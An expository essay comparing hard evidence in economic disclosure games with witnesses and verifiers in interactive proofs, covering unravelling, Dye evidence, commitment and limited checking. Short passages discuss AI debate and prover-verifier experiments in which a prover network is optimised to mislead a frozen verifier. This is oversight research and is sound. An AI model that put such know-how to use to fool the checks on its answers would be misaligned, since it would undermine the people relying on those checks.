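# Hard evidence in disclosure games and checkable witnesses in interactive proofs

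## What it means for a message to be checkable in economics and in proof theory

Economists and complexity theorists have each built a theory of how a weak party can trust a message from someone who has an interest in the answer. In economics, the weak party is a receiver, such as a buyer, a judge or an employer, and the interested party is a sender who knows something the receiver does not. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication a problem takes, the weak party is a verifier with little computing time, and the interested party is a prover that has much more and may lie. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have used ideas from complexity theory in AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human or a weaker judge.

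All of this work depends on a check, meaning any act by which the receiver, verifier or judge establishes a fact without trusting the party who claims it. Formally, the two fields assume almost the same thing when they let a message be checkable, but they differ on what the checking party knows before the message arrives and on what stops a liar.

### Hard evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk if any sender can send it at no cost, whatever is true. In a cheap-talk game, as Titova and Zhang (2025) describe it in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, the sender has the same set of messages in every state of the world. Suppose that every job applicant wants to be hired, able or not. Then every applicant says whatever works best on employers, and employers learn nothing about ability from it. Cheap talk can still inform when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree, because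 different senders then want different responses. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys models in which the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are, so only evidence can carry information.

Hard evidence is a message available only to senders of whom a certain fact is true. To make this exact, write T for the set of possible types, where a type is everything the sender privately knows, including which evidence she holds. Write L for the set of all evidence messages, and M(t) for the messages in L that type t is able to send. A disclosure game is then a game in which an informed sender chooses a message from M(t) and a receiver acts on it. If the sender shows message m, she has proved that her type is one of those who could have shown it:

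M⁻¹(m) = {t ∈ T : m ∈ M(t)}

Under this definition, what m proves depends only on who could send it, not on what it says. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a deed to a house with the sender's name on it, which proves that she either has owned a house or has obtained a forged document. The forger stays in the set of possible senders because he could show the same document.

In their main example, an agent is either type p, who can play the piano, or type n, who can't. The possible messages are c, playing a classical sonata, and r, banging on the keys at random, so M(p) = {c, r} and M(n) = {r}. Playing the sonata proves that the agent is p. Banging on the keys proves nothing, since both types can do it, so a non-player has no way to prove that he can't play. Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) give a version with money, in which someone with $20 can prove that he has at least $10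 by showing it, but can never prove that he doesn't have more hidden.

The second way to write the model drops the messages and lists the events (subsets of T) that each type can prove:

E(t) = {E ⊆ T : E = M⁻¹(m) for some m ∈ M(t)}

For the piano, E(p) = {{p}, T} and E(n) = {T}, where proving T proves nothing. The two forms are equivalent if E(t) meets two conditions.

- Truth: if type t can prove E, then t is in E.
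- Consistency: if some type can prove E, and s is in E, then type s can prove E as well.

Consistency requires that any type a piece of evidence fails to rule out must also have that evidence. Suppose there are three types, a, b and c, and a modeller specifies that a can prove "a or b" while b and c cannot. A receiver who sees a's message can then rule out b, because b doesn't have that message. The message therefore actually proves "a", and the modeller has described the evidence wrongly.

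The modeller chooses how much evidence to give the sender. Titova and Zhang let her name any set of states that contains the true one, so she can be vague by including other states. She can therefore prove any true fact, which economists call complete provability. The piano example falls well short of this, because n has no evidence for {n}. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) studies a class of games in which each type can reveal itself or pass as any type below it, roughly as in Lipman's example of the man with the $20.

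### Witnesses, provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists start from a string x, called the input, and a claim about it, such as "x is a composite number". Write F for the set of inputs of which the claim is true. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP by means of a checking relation R(x, w), a test on pairs of strings that an algorithm can carry out in polynomial time, i.e. in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of its input. F is in NP if there are such an R and a fixed k with

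x ∈ F ⟺ there is a w with |w| ≤ |x|ᵏ and R(x, w)

The string w is the witness. The bound on its length is there because a weak verifier has to be able to read it.

For composite numbers, R(x, w) holds when w is greater than 1, smaller than x, and divides x. If x = 8051, then 83 is a witness because 83 × 97 = 8051, and the verifier can check this with one division. Cook notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can now tell whether a number is composite without a witness. But complexity theorists think ordinary computers have no fast algorithm for finding a factor, and the RSA encryption scheme relies on this. Satisfiability is a cleaner example because nobody knows a fast algorithm even for the yes-or-no question. Here x is a logical formula, the claim is that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and any such assignment is a witness.

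A proof system for F is complete if every input in F has a proof that the verifier accepts. It is sound if no input outside F has such a proof. For NP, these are the two directions of the ⟺ above.

In an interactive proof, the verifier may ask questions and toss coins. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define it as an exchange over several rounds between a polynomial-time verifier and a prover of unlimited power, on an input x that both of them have. If x is in F, some honest prover gets the verifier to accept with certainty; if x is not in F, no prover at all gets it to accept with probability above a stated δ. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also let the verifier wrongly reject a true claim now and then, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. (There is also a weaker soundness that holds only against cheaters with bounded computing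 time.)

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an NP proof to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. A verifier who can ask the prover random questions can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A refereed game adds a second prover to an interactive proof. In *Short Quantum Games*, a yes-prover tries to get the verifier to accept the input x and a no-prover tries to get it to reject, while the verifier, as referee, enforces the rules and announces the winner. The prover on the true side must have a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the other prover does. This requirement replaces completeness and soundness. According to *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), such games can decide exactly the problems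 solvable in exponential time. AI debate is related to these games.

An oracle is a black box that answers questions. Cook traces the idea to Alan Turing, whose machines could use one to determine whether a string belonged to some set. In AI debate theory the oracle often represents human judgement, and Chen and colleagues also use it to represent a large database such as the web. A query is one question to the oracle, or one look at a single position of a hidden string. Theorists count queries because each one may take a person's time. Chen and colleagues have in mind a long legal contract written by a language model, where having a person read every passage would take far too much effort for a single training label.

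### The translation

Which types can send which messages is a binary relation, and so is the relation R(x, w) between inputs and strings. One can therefore turn a proof system into an evidence structure by treating the input x as the type and letting M(x) be the set of witnesses that the verifier would accept for x.

In the example of composite numbers, the message 83 proves the event "x is a multiple of 83 greater than 83". 83 can serve as a witness for every number in that event, so consistency holds, as it would for any R. Every number in the event is also composite, so a verifier who accepts on seeing 83 never accepts a prime.

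| Disclosure game | Proof system | Where the fit is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence must be true | Soundness | Soundness can fail with a small stated probability |
| Every type in F has a message proving membership of F | Completeness | Economists may assume this or drop it; it is part of the definition of a proof system |
| Proof is available on one side only | The presumed asymmetry between NP and coNP | The first is about what senders are able to do, the second is a conjecture about the length of proofs |

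On the first row, the two models differ in how cheating can succeed. In an interactive proof, the error comes from the verifier's own coin flips, and the verifier can reduce it by repetition. Chen and colleagues run σ copies in parallel to reduce it to 2^(−σ). In an evidence model, evidence is true with certainty, but the event it proves includes the possibility of fraud, as with the forged deed. Examining the same deed again does not help the receiver, because how far the deed should persuade her depends on how common she thinks forgers are.

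The two models also stop a liar in different ways. In a disclosure game, the liar doesn't have the message he would need, just as someone who can't play an instrument can't perform a sonata on it. In a proof system, he can send a false message, but the verifier rejects it. For example, anyone can claim that 83 is a factor of 8053, which is prime, but the verifier divides, finds a remainder of 2, and rejects the claim. For many purposes this difference doesn't matter, since a message that always fails helps the liar no more than one he can't send. It matters when we ask who has to reject false messages and how much work that takes.

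The second row leaves out a difference in motives. Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, and the definition stipulates an honest prover who delivers it. Economists can't assume that the sender will do the same, because she chooses whichever available message gives her the highest payoff. She may withhold a proof, and the receiver will draw conclusions from her silence, which is where the unravelling argument starts.

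The third row uses the class coNP, which contains the sets whose complements are in NP. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows of short witnesses for all unsatisfiable formulas. Cook gives the equivalent case of tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment. As he explains, the conjecture that NP and coNP differ is equivalent to the claim that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies.

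This resembles the piano example, but the causes differ. The non-player can't prove that he can't play, because the pianist could imitate him however long he performed. An unsatisfiable formula always has a proof that it is unsatisfiable: a list of all its assignments with a note that each one fails. With n variables, though, the list has 2ⁿ lines. Some formulas seem to have no proof that is much shorter, but no one has proved this.

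The asymmetry between proving a claim and proving its negation doesn't always hold in either field. In disclosure games, it disappears under the assumption of complete provability, which lets the sender prove any true claim. Cook gives a computational example without the asymmetry, the problem of deciding whether b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. Such a divisor is a witness for "yes", and the complete prime factorisation of b is a witness for "no".

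### A public input and a private type

The translation above is slightly inaccurate because it treats x as the sender's type. Types are private, but the verifier in an NP proof knows x. The *Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* describes the prover and verifier as reading a common input, and Hammond and Adam-Day's games also begin with everyone observing x. A verifier given 8051 knows every digit and is unsure only of a logical consequence of those digits, which it could work out alone with enough time.

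The receiver in a disclosure game does not know the sender's type t and cannot compute it. An employer, for example, cannot compute whether an applicant plays the piano, but she learns something about the world when she hears the applicant play a sonata. A verifier knows the statement x and can test whether R(x, w) holds for a given witness w. The receiver cannot test whether m ∈ M(t) holds for the true t in the same way, because she would already need to know t. She can only observe the message m and infer the set of types who could have sent it.

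Economists assume that the receiver uses Bayes' rule and can calculate without limit. A witness proving that 8051 is composite would be worthless to her, since she would already have worked that out. Each field sets aside the difficulty that the other studies, so a theorem about a verifier with limited computing time doesn't by itself apply to a receiver who lacks facts.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a toy task in which messages are checkable in the economists' sense, although they describe it in the language of proofs. They trained two small neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The prover receives a single bit x and is trained to make the verifier answer 1, whatever the value of x. The verifier receives only the prover's message, which is one of K tokens (16 in the experiment). The prover cannot send token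 1 when x = 0, or token 0 when x = 1, but it can always send any of the other tokens. In the notation above, token 1 is in M(1) but not in M(0), so it is hard evidence that x = 1.

The verifier learned to answer 1 only when it received token 1. Anil and colleagues then froze it and kept optimising the prover against it. Every "1" it gave was still correct, and it missed no true case. They had trained a second verifier with a fully cooperative prover, and none of its "1" answers were correct once the prover was optimised against it. I would not read much into numbers from a task this small. The experimenters also wrote in the restriction on tokens by hand, so the result is about learning to use evidence and leaves open where evidence comes from.

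Interactive proofs and disclosure games also differ in who has to commit. Soundness is a guarantee about one fixed verifier against all provers, so the verifier must commit to its rule first. The receiver in Titova and Zhang's game doesn't commit to a rule. She takes her best action given what she believes after the message. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play theoretically. Complete and sound protocols were equilibria in only three of them, and in all three the verifier picks its rule before it sees the input and no later than the prover picks its strategy. When the prover moves first, its best policy is to reveal nothing about the answer.

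### Reading a hidden input by queries

A public input is more like a private type when the verifier cannot read all of it. In Anil and colleagues' second task, each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue cells containing one 3 × 3 plus sign, and the verifier has to say whether the plus is red. It can process only a portion of the image, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover can send any coordinates, but a misleading tip fails because the verifier looks at the patch and sees no red plus there. When the experimenters froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to fool it, 99% of its "red" answers were still correct.

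Theorists call the general version an interactive proof of proximity. Chen and colleagues split the input into an explicit part x, which the verifier reads in full, and an implicit part Q, a long string that the verifier can only query one position at a time. The verifier makes far fewer queries than Q has positions, so it doesn't know most of Q, much as the receiver doesn't know the type.

Reading only a few entries of Q weakens soundness. Suppose Q has a million entries and, for simplicity, that the verifier can recognise a wrong entry. If a single entry is wrong, 500 random queries will find it with probability 0.05%. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 500 queries will miss all of them with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So the definition only requires the verifier to reject when Q differs from every valid string in at least a fraction ε of its positions. *A Structural Theorem for Local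 Algorithms* (2020) concludes that the verifier can be sure only that the statement is close to a correct one. In the best construction that Chen and colleagues cite, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε. The verifier needs the prover's help because most interesting properties of a long string don't show up in any single entry.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) comes even closer to the economist's picture. Even the honest prover reads the input only through queries, but soundness must hold against a cheating prover that has unlimited computing power and sees the entire input. The cheating prover corresponds to an informed sender, and the verifier to a receiver who sees only parts of the input.

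The verifier picks which positions to read and gets the true entries whatever the prover would prefer, whereas in a disclosure game the sender picks what to show.

The verifier also needs a source for the true entry. Chen and colleagues face this problem in their construction, where Q is a record of all the oracle queries made by a long computation, with their answers. The verifier has no reliable copy of this record, so it has to ask the prover for the entries, and the prover may make them up. To address this, the verifier sends those queries to the oracle itself and compares the answers. It also needs further proofs that the computation would really have made these queries. Where one query depends on earlier answers, these proofs use checksums to hold the prover to a single version of the record.

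I take this to mean that query access amounts to an evidence assumption. Something outside the protocol has to guarantee that querying position i returns the symbol actually stored there.

### What each side takes as given

Economists leave M(t) unexplained. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* lists the message mapping among the ingredients that define a game, along with the set of types, the prior beliefs and the sender's payoff. Such a model doesn't explain how the employer recognises a sonata, how much effort it takes her to listen, or why deeds are hard to forge. This is partly a strength, since the same model can cover a deed, a laboratory result or a piano recital. But every result is conditional on M, and M can be wrong. If some non-players can play one sonata by rote, for example, then c no longer proves p.

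Proof theorists, by contrast, specify the check down to the number of steps, rounds, queries and coin tosses, but take the input as given. Chen and colleagues note that the classical results assume a computation specified in a well-defined mathematical way, such as a Turing machine. Proof theorists don't ask whether the input x correctly records anything outside the computer. For example, a verifier can be certain that a column of sales figures adds up to the stated total without knowing whether the sales took place.

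Facts of that sort can enter a proof system through the oracle. Its answers are assumed to be correct, just as evidence in a disclosure game is assumed to be true. When the oracle stands for a person's judgement, someone still has to find out how often that person is right.

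## A seller who can prove quality, and what silence tells the buyer

A seller who can prove his product's quality may choose not to, and the buyer must then decide what to infer from his silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose what they know or only forbid them to lie. He considered the seller with the most reason to mislead, a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before and never will again.

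In Grossman's model, a seller can make any true statement about his product, however vague, and the buyer can have it checked after the sale at no cost. A diamond seller, for example, guarantees the weight in writing, and the buyer can return the stone if a third party finds that it weighs less. If a statement comes without such a guarantee, buyers act as if the seller had said nothing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result with a salesman whose commission rises with the size of the buyer's order. He has several pieces of data about the product and may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any.

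### Unravelling with four qualities

Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove any true statement about it for free, and wants the highest price. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

1. If all four sellers stay silent, the buyer pays the average, 2.5. The seller of quality 4 can get 4 by proving it, so he does.
2. Now only qualities 1, 2 and 3 remain silent, and the buyer pays 2 for silence. The seller of quality 3 does better by proving it.
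3. The price of silence falls to 1.5, so the seller of quality 2 proves his quality too.
4. Only quality 1 is left. Its seller gets 1 whether he speaks or not.

Economists call this unravelling. The steps are a way of finding the equilibrium, and the players don't have to carry them out in order. Vague statements unravel in the same way. If the sellers of 3 and 4 both said "at least 3", the buyer would pay 3.5, so the seller of 4 would prove his exact quality instead.

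Milgrom's proof skips the steps. Any seller can prove his exact quality, so in equilibrium no seller gets a price below his quality. The buyer pays expected quality, so the four prices must average 2.5, the same as the four qualities. Since no seller's price is below his quality and the averages are equal, each seller's price must equal his quality.

What holds this equilibrium together is the buyer's response to messages that prove less than everything. She has skeptical beliefs if, after any message, she assumes the worst type that could have sent it. Since she pays what she expects, the price after message m is

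min{t ∈ T : m ∈ M(t)}

In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and the seller knows the number. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. If he says it holds at least six, she concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

Against such a buyer, the seller only needs to rule out qualities worse than his own and gains nothing by ruling out better ones. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome in this pricing model exactly when every type can prove an event in which it is the lowest type. Lipman's man with $20 meets this condition, since he can prove that he has at least $20. Unravelling therefore works with one-sided evidence, provided the seller can use it to rule out lower qualities.

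### The buyer's inference and the verifier's default

An NP verifier rejects when it receives no witness, and the rejection means only that no one has proved the claim. A skeptical buyer also gives the worst treatment to a seller who proves nothing, but does so by inferring low quality from the silence. The verifier makes no such inference, because it applies a rule fixed before the exchange began. If nobody sends a nontrivial factor of 8051, the verifier rejects the claim that 8051 is composite, although the claim is true. Soundness holds against every possible prover, including a lazy one or one who wants to be rejected, so the rule doesn't depend on the prover's motives.

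To interpret silence, the buyer needs to know what the seller wants. Suppose a homeowner can prove whether his roof leaks. If he wants a low valuation from a tax assessor and says nothing about the roof, the assessor should conclude that it is sound. If he is selling the house, wants a high price and says nothing about the roof, a buyer should conclude that it leaks.

She also needs to know what he could have shown. If the seller doesn't know the quality, or if proof is expensive, he may be silent for reasons other than low quality. Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no past experience with the seller, because she works out his quality from his incentives. The argument therefore covers new products, but it depends heavily on her reasoning correctly. Suppose a naive buyer pays 2.5 when a seller stays silent, because that is the average quality across all sellers. The sellers of 3 and 4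 prove their quality, the sellers of 1 and 2 keep quiet, and she pays 2.5 for goods worth 1.5 on average.

A verifier could reason like the buyer if it knew that the prover wants acceptance and can always find a satisfying assignment when one exists. It could then infer from the prover's silence that a formula is unsatisfiable, a fact that may have no short witness. But this inference rests on a belief about the prover, which would be wrong if the prover had searched badly or had some reason to want a rejection. Proof theorists design protocols so that nobody has to rely on such beliefs.

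### When some sellers have no proof

Milgrom pointed out that his model makes the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify the product data and also a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that the number of pieces of data could instead be random and unverifiable, but he didn't pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In the model that economists now call Dye evidence, the sender has proof of the exact value with some probability q and otherwise has no proof of anything. The receiver can't tell a sender without proof from one who is hiding it. In the language of interactive proofs, completeness fails because some true claims have no proof.

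Write v* for the price that the buyer pays after silence. A seller with proof shows it if his value is above v* and hides it if his value is below. The silent sellers are therefore everyone without proof, plus those whose proof would lower the price:

v* = E[v | no proof, or v ≤ v*]

Ben-Porath and colleagues report that this equation always has exactly one solution. Take values 1 to 4, equally likely, with proof held half the time. There are eight equally likely cases, one for each value with and without proof. If the holders of 3 and 4 disclose, six cases remain silent, and

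v* = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 6 = 13/6 ≈ 2.17

This is consistent, because 2.17 is above 2 and below 3. No other pattern of disclosure is:

| Values that holders of proof disclose | Price after silence | Who would do better by switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20/8 = 2.50 | Holders of 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 16/7 ≈ 2.29 | Holders of 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 13/6 ≈ 2.17 | Nobody |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 11/5 = 2.20 | Holders of 2 |
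| All | 10/4 = 2.50 | Holders of 1 and 2 |

A seller of quality 4 who has no proof gets 2.17, and so does a seller of quality 1 who hides proof. The buyer overpays some sellers and underpays others, but her average price over all eight cases is still 2.5. She knows that silent sellers have an average quality of 2.17, so she no longer holds the skeptical belief that a silent seller has quality 1, the lowest among those who could have stayed silent.

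As proof becomes more common, the outcome moves back towards unravelling. If sellers hold proof 90% of the time, those who can prove a quality of 2 also disclose, and the price buyers pay a silent seller drops to 1.46. At 99%, that price is about 1.06.

In a proof system for the claim "the quality is at least 3", the seller's proof is the witness. Half of the good products have no witness, so the verifier rejects them along with the bad ones, and the system fails on these good products. The definition of a proof system assigns no probability to a rejected claim, but the buyer can assign one. Two of the six silent cases have quality 3 or 4, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/3. She needs a prior over qualities and the value of q to calculate this. If either is wrong, her price is wrong too, whereas the verifier's acceptances are correct regardless of the prior and q.

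Silence becomes worse news the longer it lasts. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Shin (2003) in which a manager may receive proof at each date that a project has succeeded or failed. She discloses successes at once and never discloses failures. Suppose there is one project, success and failure are equally likely, and proof that has not yet arrived has a one-half chance of arriving at each date. After one, two and three dates of silence, the market's estimate of the probability of success falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. A late announcement of success therefore raises the share price more than an early one. If the law required her to disclose all proof, silence would mean only that none had arrived, and the price would not change.

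People who have no evidence can also be hurt when others hide theirs. Ben-Porath and colleagues cite a model of college entrance exams by Chade and Pram (2024), in which students choose whether to take a test, and those who expect to do badly skip it. If test-takers may hide their scores, universities can't tell who skipped the test from who failed it, so they think less of anyone who doesn't report a score. Students who skip the test are therefore better off if test-takers must reveal their scores.

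A sender who can hide bad results may also change what she does. In another example from the survey, a manager who cares only about the current share price chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If the market expects the safe project, it values the firm at 4 when she discloses nothing. She then prefers the risky project, because she can announce a 6 and stay silent about a 0. Choosing the safe project therefore can't be an equilibrium, even though its expected value is 4 and the risky project's is 3. In models of this kind, the firm can lose up to half of the best possible expected value. NP proofs have no equivalent problem, since the input is fixed before the prover acts.

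A seller may be unable to prove how well he built a car, but anyone can see whether it later breaks down. Grossman's partial remedy is therefore a warranty against breakdown. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. With a warranty that pays $6,000 after a breakdown, she is equally well off either way and doesn't need to know how likely a breakdown is. Grossman argues that a monopolist will offer this full warranty, because buyers would read anything less as a sign of low quality. Any other contract that pays the seller more must leave the buyer worse off than not buying, and she can work this out. The argument assumes that the buyer is risk-averse and can't affect the chance of a breakdown.

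### A buyer who can only accept or refuse

Each step of the unravelling argument relies on the price rising a little whenever the buyer's opinion of the quality rises. Suppose instead that the price is fixed at 2.25 and the buyer only decides whether to buy. If she knew the quality, she would buy at 3 or 4 and refuse at 1 or 2.

Full revelation is still an equilibrium. The buyer refuses unless she sees proof that the quality is at least 3, and the sellers of 3 and 4 provide it. But in another equilibrium, nobody reveals anything. Average quality is 2.5, which is more than the price, so the buyer accepts a silent seller. The seller of a 4 could improve her opinion of his product, but he already has the sale, which is the best he can get.

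Titova and Zhang work out which outcomes can occur in equilibrium when the sender can make any true statement and the receiver has a finite set of actions. An outcome specifies the receiver's action in each state of the world. Every equilibrium outcome meets two conditions.

- Incentive compatibility: in each state, the sender does at least as well as he would by revealing the state. In the buying example, every seller of a 3 or a 4 must make a sale.
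- Obedience: each action is the receiver's best choice on average over the states in which she takes it. The goods that she buys must be worth at least 2.25 on average, and the goods that she refuses at most 2.25.

Conversely, any deterministic outcome (one that leaves nothing to chance within a state) that meets both conditions is an equilibrium outcome. In the example, the buyer must buy from the sellers of 3 and 4, and she may also buy from the seller of 1, the seller of 2, both or neither. All four outcomes are equilibria, even the one in which 1, 3 and 4 sell but 2 does not. In that equilibrium, the sellers of 1, 3 and 4 all say "my quality is 1, 3 or 4", which the seller of a 2 can't truthfully say. If the price rises to 2.75, only two of the four outcomes are still equilibria, the one in which the buyer buys 3 and 4 and the one in which she buys 2, 3 and 4.

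These two conditions match those for a proof system if buying counts as accepting the claim that the product is worth its price. Incentive compatibility corresponds to completeness, because the buyer accepts every true claim. Proof theorists get this by assuming an honest prover, but here it follows from the seller's self-interest. Obedience is much weaker than soundness. When nobody reveals anything, the buyer is willing to buy because the purchase is worth it on average, even though she accepts a false claim half of the time, which a sound verifier would never do.

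### Fixed rules and the value of commitment

A verifier in an interactive proof follows its rule whatever message it receives, but the buyer in Milgrom's model can't commit to a rule in advance. In one equilibrium, she resolves to ignore every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this equilibrium as unreasonable because a buyer who received precise information would use it.

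A receiver who can't commit can lose almost all of its payoff, as an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues shows. The sender's type is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001, and each of the others has probability 1/1001. Type 1,000 can't prove anything, while every other type can prove exactly what it is. The receiver names a number and gets a payoff of 1 if it is the true type and 0 otherwise. The sender wants the receiver to name as high a number as possible.

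Without commitment, the receiver responds to silence by naming the most likely type. Type 1,000 is always silent and is twice as likely as any other type, so she names 1,000. No sender can do better than being named 1,000, so they all stay silent, and she is right with probability 2/1001.

If she commits to naming 0 after silence and the true type after proof, every type from 1 to 999 prefers proof to being named 0, so she is right with probability 999/1001. Once all the other types have proved themselves, silence can only come from type 1,000, so her rule requires her to give an answer she knows is wrong. She would like to name 1,000 instead, but if the senders expected that, they would all go silent again.

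The outcome is different if the receiver's loss is instead the square of the distance between her number and the true type. Starting again from the rule of naming 0 after silence, she can raise the 0 to 1 without losing any disclosures that matter, and this brings her closer to type 1,000. If she then raises it to 2, type 1 joins the silent group, but her loss on type 1 is small compared with her gain on type 1,000. She can continue until the number equals the average of the silent types, which in this example is about 61.8, with types 1 to 61 and type 1,000 all silent. That is exactly the Dye cutoff, which she would have reached without commitment.

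Ben-Porath and colleagues give a general condition under which commitment adds nothing. The receiver must have an optimal rule under which she does equally well whichever of his best replies the sender chooses. The guessing game does not meet this condition. If no sender were indifferent between proof and silence, the receiver could name 1,000 slightly more often after silence without losing any proofs. Her best rule therefore leaves some senders indifferent, and she does worse if they choose silence.

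Accept-or-refuse problems pass the test as long as no sender is indifferent between the two answers. For the buyer who faces a price of 2.25, the result implies that some equilibrium is as good as commitment. That equilibrium is full revelation, which gives her an average gain of 0.625. Commitment can still help her, because there is also an equilibrium without revelation, where her gain is only 0.25. She could rule that equilibrium out by announcing in advance that she will buy only with proof, and sticking to it.

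Commitment can also help the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate before he knows the truth, and the law obliges him to report everything he finds. As Titova and Zhang recount, his best investigation gets every guilty defendant convicted, along with 3/7 of the innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of the time. A prosecutor who already knows the truth and chooses which true statement to make can't achieve this. Whenever the defendant was innocent, the prosecutor would choose the statement that leads to conviction, so the judge would stop believing it. The judge then convicts only the guilty, 30% of the time. Titova and Zhang show that this gap disappears when the receiver has two actions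 and the states form a continuum, and that it becomes small when there are many states and each is unlikely.

The duty to report everything is essential to the prosecutor's 60%. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public experiment and can then run more in private, showing only the results he likes. He can't reach his commitment payoff in any equilibrium if he could gain from such selective disclosure after his best public experiment and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments he can run.

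The receiver needs commitment most when checking costs her money. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an official who must give one job slot to one of several departments and can learn a department's true need at a cost. In the best scheme, she checks the highest claim above some threshold, and the departments tell the truth because they expect the check. But if they tell the truth, the check will reveal nothing new, so once the claims are in, she would rather save the money. If the departments expect her to skip the check, they have no reason to be honest. An NP verifier doesn't have this problem because, by definition, it runs R(x, w) on every witness it receives, even when the prover is probably honest.

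## A receiver who can check only one claim

An NP verifier tests the whole witness before it accepts. But an employer who has time to call only one former boss, or a judge who has time to investigate only one of two testimonies, has to decide after checking a single fact. What she can learn depends on who picks the fact and on what a liar loses if it contradicts him.

Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the piano example to show how such a limit affects evidence. Some applicants play only classical music, some only blues, some both and some neither, and each has time to play only one piece. An applicant who plays both can prove that she plays classical music or that she plays blues, but she can't prove that she plays both. Economists call evidence normal when a sender can present everything she can prove at the same time. This applicant's evidence isn't normal, unlike that of the sellers in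 the unravelling argument.

### The sender picks

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a product has several attributes, each good or bad, and the buyer values it by the number of good ones. The seller has time to prove only one attribute. Suppose there are five, each good with probability one half. In one equilibrium, the seller shows a good attribute picked at random. The buyer learns only that at least one of the five is good, so she pays about 2.58.

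In a more informative equilibrium, the seller shows the first good attribute on the list. If he proves that the third one is good, the buyer concludes that the two above it are bad. She counts one good attribute, expects one more from the last two, and pays 2. The price is 3 if he shows the first attribute, 2.5 if he shows the second, and so on down to 1 for the fifth. An earlier attribute always earns more, so the seller shows the earliest one he can. When he shows the third attribute, the buyer checks only that one and infers the other two from his failure to show them. As with unravelling, this inference is reliable only if she is right about how he behaves.

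Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, also let the speaker pick the evidence, and looked for the listener's best rule for which facts should persuade her. In one example, each of five independent facts supports the speaker's position with probability one half. The listener wants to accept if at least three do, but the speaker can present only two.

If the receiver accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong whenever exactly two facts support the sender, which is 10 of the 32 possible states. If she insists on two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3, she errs in five states. She wrongly accepts in the four states where the only two supporting facts are neighbours, and she wrongly rejects when only facts 1, 3 and 5 support him, because he has no neighbouring pair to show. The best rule puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and accepts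 two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts must have two in the same group, so she never rejects a good case, and she wrongly accepts in only four states.

The grouping can be arbitrary, but it helps because a speaker with only two good facts often has a pair that the listener won't accept. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener gains nothing by randomizing her response when the speaker picks the evidence.

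### The listener picks

Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), models a speaker who knows two aspects of his case and makes a claim about both. The listener chooses one aspect to check, then accepts or rejects his case. A speaker with a bad case loses nothing by lying, because the listener can't fine him and would reject his case if he told the truth.

In one example, each aspect is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept if the two add up to at least 1. If she ignores the speaker and always checks the first aspect, her best rule is to accept if it is at least 1/2, and she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead checks an aspect that he claims is high and accepts if it is at least 2/3, she is wrong only a sixth of the time. The threshold has to be higher because he directs her to the larger of his two numbers.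 If that number is t, the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so the chance that they add up to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t, which reaches one half at t = 2/3.

Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the L-principle to prove that no rule does better. Suppose an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of their past jobs. Ann did well in both, Bob only in the first and Carl only in the second, and all three claim to have done well in both. If the employer rejects the claim unchecked, she is wrong about Ann. If she checks only the first job, she wrongly hires Bob, and if she checks only the second, she wrongly hires Carl. Whatever she does, she is wrong about at least one of them, so the three probabilities of a mistake add up to at least 1, even if she chooses at random.

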